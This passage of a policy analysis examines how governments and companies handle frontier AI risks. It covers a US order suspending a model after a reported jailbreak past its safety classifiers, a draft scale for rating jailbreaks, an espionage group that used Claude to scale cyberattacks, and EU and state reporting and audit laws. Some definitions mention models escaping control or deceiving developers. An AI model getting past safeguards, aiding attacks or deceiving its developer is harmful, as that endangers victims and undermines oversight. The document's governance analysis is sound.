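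By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

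### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones slip through. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user can therefore get past the classifiers without getting anything dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak:

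| Jailbreak | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Minor | Something within the safety margin, such as a flaw that other models can also find |
| Narrow but harmful | One specific kind of dangerous help |
| Universal | Dangerous help of many kinds |

Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor. A jailbreak's breadth matters because an attack takes many steps, and if the jailbreak worked for only one of them, a group like GTG-1002 would need other means for the rest. But breadth alone is a poor measure of danger, because a narrow jailbreak could be very serious if it let people reliably find unknown flaws in widely used software.

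When Lutnick wrote his letter, developers and governments had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Security researchers have long had a standard for rating software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, however easy or widely known it is, so Amazon's finding would score 0 if Anthropic's tests are right.

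Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been severe, but today it would score 0 because every scanner detects it. This is sensible for a single flaw, but across a whole industry it raises the same problem as marginal risk does for open-weight models. As freely available models get better at hacking, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability gets a lower score. The scale also doesn't set the level at which a government should withdraw a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how the scale rates jailbreaks of its own models, although Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop it.

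Anthropic argued that if any narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers could release almost nothing. Gray Swan's November competition supports this, since attackers got past the safeguards of every model in it. Even the new classifier may miss up to 1% of attempts using Amazon's technique, so someone who kept trying might well succeed eventually. Anthropic says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker needs. Commerce accepted this remaining risk when it lifted the order, but other developers can't infer from that decision how many failures the department would tolerate or how serious they could be.

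### Acting before the extent is known

On 12 June officials did not know how much the bypass let users do. Several companies had called them about the model within three days of its release. According to Anthropic, the underlying model was better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Thorough testing would take days, and in the meantime any subscriber who discovered the technique could use it. Unlike the theft of secrets in a break-in, shutting down a hosted model can be reversed within hours.

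As an invented example, suppose that switching a model off costs $30 million a day and that testers need three days to find out how broad a bypass is. If the bypass is broad and the model stays on, attackers will do $5 billion of damage in those three days. A three-day suspension costs $90 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the bypass is broad exceeds 90 ÷ 5,000, or 1.8%. If the tests find nothing and that chance falls to 0.1%, another three days would still cost $90 million but prevent only $5 million of expected damage.

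The argument for acting early therefore justifies only a short suspension, and it weakens as testers fail to find anything worse. Fable 5 was offline for more than 18 days. Anthropic had said on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws, and government testers with Amazon's report could presumably have checked that within a few days. Judging by the public evidence, officials had reasonable grounds to suspend the model briefly, but not for this long. Secret evidence about Chinese access could change that judgement.

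Suspending a model also hurts defenders who use it. In their open letter, the experts warned against taking away the best defensive tools without good reason while America's adversaries were advancing rapidly. This objection applies mainly to Mythos 5, because Fable 5 already refused much security work.

### Why export control fitted badly

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software or technical information leave the country. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without first writing a general rule, which made export controls an attractive way to act quickly on a Friday afternoon.

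Lutnick cited two powers, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. One, from a 2018 law, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The other lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

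Neither power fit the order well. Anthropic's customers use its model over the internet and don't receive the weights. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce lacked the power. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but Lutnick applied the order to foreigners from every country, including allies.

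Restricting access by nationality was also the wrong approach if the worry was a jailbreak. The jailbreak would have worked just as well for an American criminal, whom the order allowed to keep using Fable 5. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality. A company that could do so could have complied with the order and still left the jailbreak available to millions of people.

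An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the order within weeks, much sooner than courts usually settle such questions.

### What a purpose-built power would need

Anthropic agreed in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law could turn that into something like this:

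| | The order of 12 June | A purpose-built power |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | A suspected bypass that gives dangerous help beyond freely available tools |
| Evidence | A spoken description, by Anthropic's account | A written report to the developer, and a test by government specialists |
| Time limit | None | A few days, renewable only on new evidence |
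| Appeal | A licence application or an ordinary lawsuit | A fast hearing before a judge who can see secret evidence |

The threshold for ordering a three-day pause could be lower than for a longer one, because officials know less at the start. They should also have to consider a smaller step first, such as blocking only the affected requests. Anthropic eventually did roughly that by sending blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

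A written demand with a deadline would also have prevented much of the argument about who refused what. It would protect the government too, by leaving less room for suspicion about its motives. In March, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this quarrel influenced the order. But in September Lutnick described Anthropic as "back on the right side" with the administration, according to Curi (2026), in *Lutnick*, which makes it harder to believe that the order rested only on technical facts.

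One objection is that procedure gives a reluctant company ways to stall. Congress could address this by making a suspension take effect immediately and letting the company appeal afterward. A law should also discourage companies from reporting trivial jailbreaks to get a competitor's model taken down, and the requirement for a government test would help. A suspension could not recall an open-weight model once its weights were published, so officials would have to act before then.

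### Voluntary review and informal pressure

Most other federal measures are voluntary for companies. CAISI has testing agreements with the major developers, and Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. The executive order of 2 June added a voluntary review period for "covered frontier models" and a clearinghouse through which agencies handle information about software flaws.

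After the suspension, companies had reason to doubt that government review of new models was entirely voluntary in practice. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and another person called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the White House's request. The company said it did not believe this kind of process should become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). A developer that gets such a request has no published test to meet, and knows that the order against Anthropic took Fable 5 offline.

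The White House Accord of 29 September, in which six companies promised monitoring and outside evaluation, is also voluntary and has no legal force. It may reveal problems earlier, but it gives the government no power to suspend a model if the developer disagrees about the danger. If such a disagreement happened again, officials would probably have to choose between informal pressure and another export control letter.

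## Laws on reporting, audits and outside assessors

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating developers of the most capable AI models, so officials there can rely on more than an export control letter. Depending on the law, developers must look for serious risks, report serious incidents or hire an outside auditor. These duties can help when tests miss something, because officials who learn of a problem can warn other companies and possible victims. But each law defines which risks and incidents count, and the American definitions leave out most of the misuse described so far.

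### What the EU requires

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe must evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A systemic risk comes from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

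The Act gives little detail, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice on how to comply, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. CSET explains that regulators will presume a company that follows the Code is complying with the Act, although the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

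The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with misuse. Signatories must always assess four named risks:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
2. loss of human control over a model
3. large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
4. harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Each company must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, then decide which of them are systemic. It must draw on examples that include child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. This duty makes it harder for a company to overlook a harm, but the company can still consider a harm and dismiss it.

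For each of the four named risks, a company must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It may use other criteria only for risks outside the four. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 has no levels for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with this requirement. A company may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add protections and, if necessary, restrict the model or take it off the market.

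The Code also sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

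The deadline for reporting runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Indirect involvement counts, and the company must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model was a cause. It must also check sources such as police reports, news and social media rather than just wait for complaints. After the first report, it sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

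Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is not yet clear whether this principle will hold in practice. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting unclear. A company can therefore argue over what makes a breach "serious" or how indirect a cause can be.

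### Three American state laws

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), a law firm. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that includes thresholds for dangerous capabilities, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. But the framework only has to deal with catastrophic risk, which has a narrow definition. A single incident must contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The model must also do one of three things, as O’Melveny, another law firm, summarises them:

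- help someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

A developer must report any "critical safety incident". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control or by unauthorised access to a model's weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

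New York and Illinois use much the same definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The details of New York's law below come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The details of Illinois's SB 315 below come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

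| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

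These penalties are small for the largest companies. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The maximum EU fine for the same company would be $600 million. A public finding that a company broke a safety law might worry it more than the fine.

California protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. They may report violations of the law, or substantial dangers to public safety, to their managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities. However, the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* applies the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion to the whistleblower rules. An OpenAI reviewer who called the Canadian police about one dangerous user would therefore probably need to rely on other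 laws for protection.

Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Ho (2026) reports in *California Just Built an AI Enforcement Unit* that he announced an AI oversight programme in February 2026, while his office was investigating xAI over Grok's sexualised images. But that investigation and the EU's proceedings over the same images rely on other laws. California will start publishing anonymised summaries of incident reports in 2027 and New York in 2028, so outsiders cannot yet see how many incidents companies report.

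### Four cases under EU and Californian law

The table below applies both sets of rules to the espionage campaign that used Claude, the Canadian school shooting, the Grok images and an imagined campaign of mass persuasion. It assumes the rules were fully in force, the developer had signed the EU's Code, and the harm happened where the rules apply. "Identify" means the developer had to treat that kind of harm as a risk before release.

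| Case | EU: identify | EU: report | California: identify | California: report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Yes | Probably, in 5 days | Doubtful, probably not | No |
| School shooting | Doubtful, probably not | Doubtful, perhaps in 10 days | No | No |
| Grok images | Doubtful, but must consider it | Probably, in 15 days | No | No |
| Mass persuasion | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |

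**The espionage campaign.** Cyber offence is one of the Code's named risks, and its description includes making attacks easier to scale. The group used Claude to do this. Evaluators must also try to get as much out of a model as the relevant attackers could, so they should have built something like the group's framework for splitting up the work. A break-in at a government agency is very likely a "serious cybersecurity breach". The first report would have been due within five days, about halfway through the ten days Anthropic spent investigating. The remaining doubt is how serious each confirmed break-in was.

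California law requires developers to plan for cyberattacks only if the attacks could be catastrophic and take place without meaningful human oversight. The group's operators approved several important steps for each target, so the campaign probably does not fit that description. A developer that tested for fully autonomous attacks would still have tested many of the same skills. The law would not have required a report afterwards, because the group killed nobody and caused no known loss near $1 billion. Critics of Anthropic's disclosure disputed how much of the work Claude did alone, and that question would matter in court if a similar attack did enough damage.

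**The school shooting.** Conventional violence is not among the Code's four named risks. A developer must also consider public safety, but could reasonably conclude that advice about guns does not depend on the most advanced capabilities, since older models and websites can give it too. It is less clear whether the shooting would have to be reported. One death is enough to trigger the ten-day deadline if OpenAI suspected that ChatGPT had contributed to it, and the magazine account of the shooter's chats, if accurate, would support that suspicion. But the shooting took place in Canada, and the Code does not make clear whether deaths outside the EU count.

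Neither law would have made OpenAI warn the police when it banned the shooter's account eight months before the attack. At most the account was a "near miss" under the Code, which companies only have to consider when they assess risk. California's 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents. Planning a shooting is not one, and eight deaths are too few to meet the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

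**The Grok images.** xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, but that chapter names non-consensual intimate images, so xAI would have had to consider them. It might still have decided that they were not a systemic risk, because simpler tools can also undress people in photographs. It is also unclear whether Grok's image editor runs on a model advanced enough for the Code to cover.

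If the Code did cover it, xAI probably had to report within 15 days, since publishing sexualised pictures of people without their consent is likely to breach EU privacy law and may seriously harm their mental health. Regulators would have learned little from the report, though, because the pictures were already public. Californian law would not have required a report, because the images caused no deaths and involved none of the three kinds of conduct.

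**Mass persuasion.** Harmful manipulation is a named risk, so a developer must assess it before release. Whether the developer must report a campaign afterwards is much less certain, because persuasion is usually legal and the company would have to suspect that its model had led to a listed harm, such as a breach of fundamental rights. In California, a political campaign fits none of the three kinds of conduct. A fraud that a model ran without human oversight could fit, because theft by deception counts, but only if the model took more than $1 billion in a single incident.

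California would therefore not have required a report on any of the four cases. New York and Illinois very probably wouldn't have either, and their shorter deadlines apply only to reportable incidents. The RAISE Act lets New York's regulator consider additional reporting requirements. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California instead relies on recommendations to its legislature to update the law's definitions.

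Narrow definitions make it clear to companies what the law covers and keep officials from being overwhelmed by minor reports, and other laws already deal with murder and sexual abuse. These are good reasons to reserve burdensome duties, such as holding back a model, for catastrophes, but weaker reasons to limit reporting, because a confidential report takes a company little effort and may warn others about an ongoing attack. A state could keep its present threshold for safety frameworks and set a much lower one for reports, as the EU has done by including a single death.

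### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise at any time. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

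Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that the company would not help anyone by stopping model training while its competitors raced ahead. The argument depends on how far behind the competitors are. If a competitor is one month behind, a six-month pause by the leader delays the first dangerous model by only one month, and the competitor may have weaker safeguards. If the competitor is a year behind, the same pause delays that model by the full six months.

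Chris Painter, METR's policy director, found the change understandable but worried that danger could now build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The condition about competitors is also weak because leading developers are usually close to one another, so if they all adopted it, none would ever have to pause. Anthropic's argument therefore supports a rule that binds every developer more than it supports having no rule.

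The EU's Code is partly such a rule. A signatory may not go ahead with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable, and the Code makes no exception for a company whose competitors are catching up. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so one that wanted to could make them lenient.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which makes some of their promises enforceable. This could also discourage ambitious promises, since a company that promises less has fewer commitments to break. A developer can keep its stronger commitments in a separate voluntary document, much as OpenAI has one framework for legal requirements and another of its own. No public evidence shows that SB 53 influenced Anthropic's decision. Legislators could reduce the incentive to promise less by also setting minimum standards for frameworks.

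### What an auditor would check

Illinois has gone further than California or New York in requiring checks on whether companies keep their commitments. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, the first such requirement in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work.

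The auditor assesses whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. The company must then publish a summary. The audit could reveal, for example, that staff ignored a threshold or released a model before finishing the required tests.

But an auditor who mainly compares a company with its own framework can miss harms the framework leaves out, much as nuclear inspectors in Iraq missed work that Iraq had not declared. xAI's framework did not mention sexualised images, so xAI could have passed an audit in December 2025 and flooded X with them a few weeks later. Audits would be far more useful if auditors read "material gaps" to include serious harms missing from the framework, but the law's focus on catastrophic risk suggests a narrower reading.

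Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched an organisation called AVERI in January 2026 to promote independent audits, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Brundage and his co-authors (2026) argue that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, agrees that outside assessments can build confidence in such claims, but recommends them only "where appropriate" and describes developers choosing the timing and depth. This is sensible when a company wants expert help but works poorly for an audit, because the company could steer the auditor away from its weak points.

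The way auditors are paid also threatens their independence. According to Carahsoft's summary, an Illinois auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who will want to be hired again the next year. New York requires large developers to share the cost of the office that oversees them. If a state collected audit fees in the same way and assigned the auditors itself, an auditor could criticise a company without fear of losing a customer.

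The cost of an audit matters most for developers just above the revenue threshold. A $5 million audit (an invented figure) would take 1% of annual revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but 0.025% from one that earns $20 billion. A legislature could allow simpler audits for smaller developers, as the EU allows them simpler versions of some of the paperwork in its Code.

### Access and confidentiality

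Auditors and evaluators can't check much without good access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time. They criticise the EU's Code for calling for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The Code is more specific about time, suggesting at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also allows developers to go without outside evaluators if they searched early and found nobody qualified, so developers could use a shortage of evaluators as an excuse.

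Companies have good reason to be careful about whom they give access to their models, because an outsider who can examine a model's inner workings might leak its weights or its developer's methods. A contractor's employee reportedly helped a group of outsiders get into Mythos Preview. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), by the London defence think tank RUSI, draws on consultations with 39 experts and presents a matrix that matches types of access with their risks. Companies can use it to give an evaluator only the access that a particular question requires. Testing a chatbot's refusals, for example, takes far less access than checking whether someone could remove them through further training.

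Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret. A developer that sees the questions can train its model to do well on them, and some questions about weapons are themselves sensitive. According to MINT Lab, Google DeepMind and its partners published a method in August 2026 that lets outsiders test a Gemini model without showing Google their prompts. They did not publish the model's score. A 2024 demonstration with Anthropic and the UK's AISI used GPT-2 in place of a frontier model and five rows of a public dataset in place of a confidential test. The technology is promising, but outsiders have seen little evidence of how well it works in a full evaluation.

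### Assessors who stay inside

An annual audit would probably not have caught a problem like Grok's, which grew from nothing to millions of images within days. An embedded assessor works inside the company with lasting access to its staff and records. In *Send Them In*, Leicht imagines people from an outside organisation reading OpenAI's internal messages, looking through its logs and asking to speak to executives. He argues that many of the worst risks come from decisions made long before release, such as how to set up a training run, so government needs to oversee the whole company and not just its finished models.

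For misuse, embedded assessors would help mainly after release. One at OpenAI could have seen that a dozen employees were debating whether to call the Canadian police, and asked why the rule required an imminent threat. One at xAI could have seen the growing number of complaints, but xAI already knew about the images, so an assessor who could only advise the company might have changed nothing.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The value of these promises depends on who chooses the evaluators, whether they can go to regulators without the company's permission, and whether the company can remove them.

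Assessors who spend years in one company may also start to think like its employees. Rotating them would help, but new assessors would need time to learn how the company works. All assessors would also see private conversations between users and chatbots, so a law should restrict what they can read and pass on. Even so, an embedded assessor would be more likely than an annual auditor to notice a harm that nobody had listed.

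### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies respond to outside evaluations. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and specialist organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They extracted 1,120 findings and classified 211 as possible safety hazards under the developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk.

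Casper and his co-authors found no specific and proportionate response by the company on the public record for 154 of the 179, or 86%. A response counted only if it was something like a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. They also found that 40 of the 211 hazards had influenced policy in some way, but only one had led to binding action.

The study establishes that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has responded to a warning. Its 86% figure doesn't measure how often companies ignore warnings, because a developer may fix a problem quietly or without crediting whoever found it, and there are sometimes good security reasons not to describe a repair. Not knowing is still a problem when companies cite outside testing as a reason to trust them.

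Anthropic documented its repair of the Fable 5 jailbreak that Amazon found, but only after a government order had taken the model offline, so the case is little evidence of what companies do without pressure. Casper and his co-authors recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying repairs, like those in industries such as pharmaceuticals and transport. A modest version would require a developer to tell a regulator within 30 days whether it accepts a serious finding and what it has done about it.

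### The risk of fixing immature methods in place

Critics of early regulation worry that a law will force everyone to keep using today's tests after better ones exist. The EU already has an example of this problem. Under the AI Act, a model counts as one of the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed this threshold would cover about 5 to 15 companies. When they published the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update it.

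The Code avoids the problem in its rules on testing by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods instead of naming particular tests. This allows methods to improve, but it gives regulators less to enforce, because a company can dispute what the state of the art is. Companies must also review their frameworks at least once a year. The chairs recommended regular reviews of the Code itself, for example every two years, and emergency updates in exceptional cases.

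An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits only from 2030, to give what the State Assembly called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The final law does not require audits. Delaying a requirement can also slow the industry's growth, because auditors learn by doing audits, and companies have little reason to pay for them until the law requires it.

Illinois's approach makes sense as a first step, because checking whether a company ran the tests it promised takes much less scientific knowledge than judging whether its model is safe. But the public may mistake a finding that the company ran its tests for a finding that the model is safe. An AI auditor could reduce that risk by listing the serious kinds of misuse that the company's framework leaves out, much as nuclear inspectors now say when they can vouch only for declared material.
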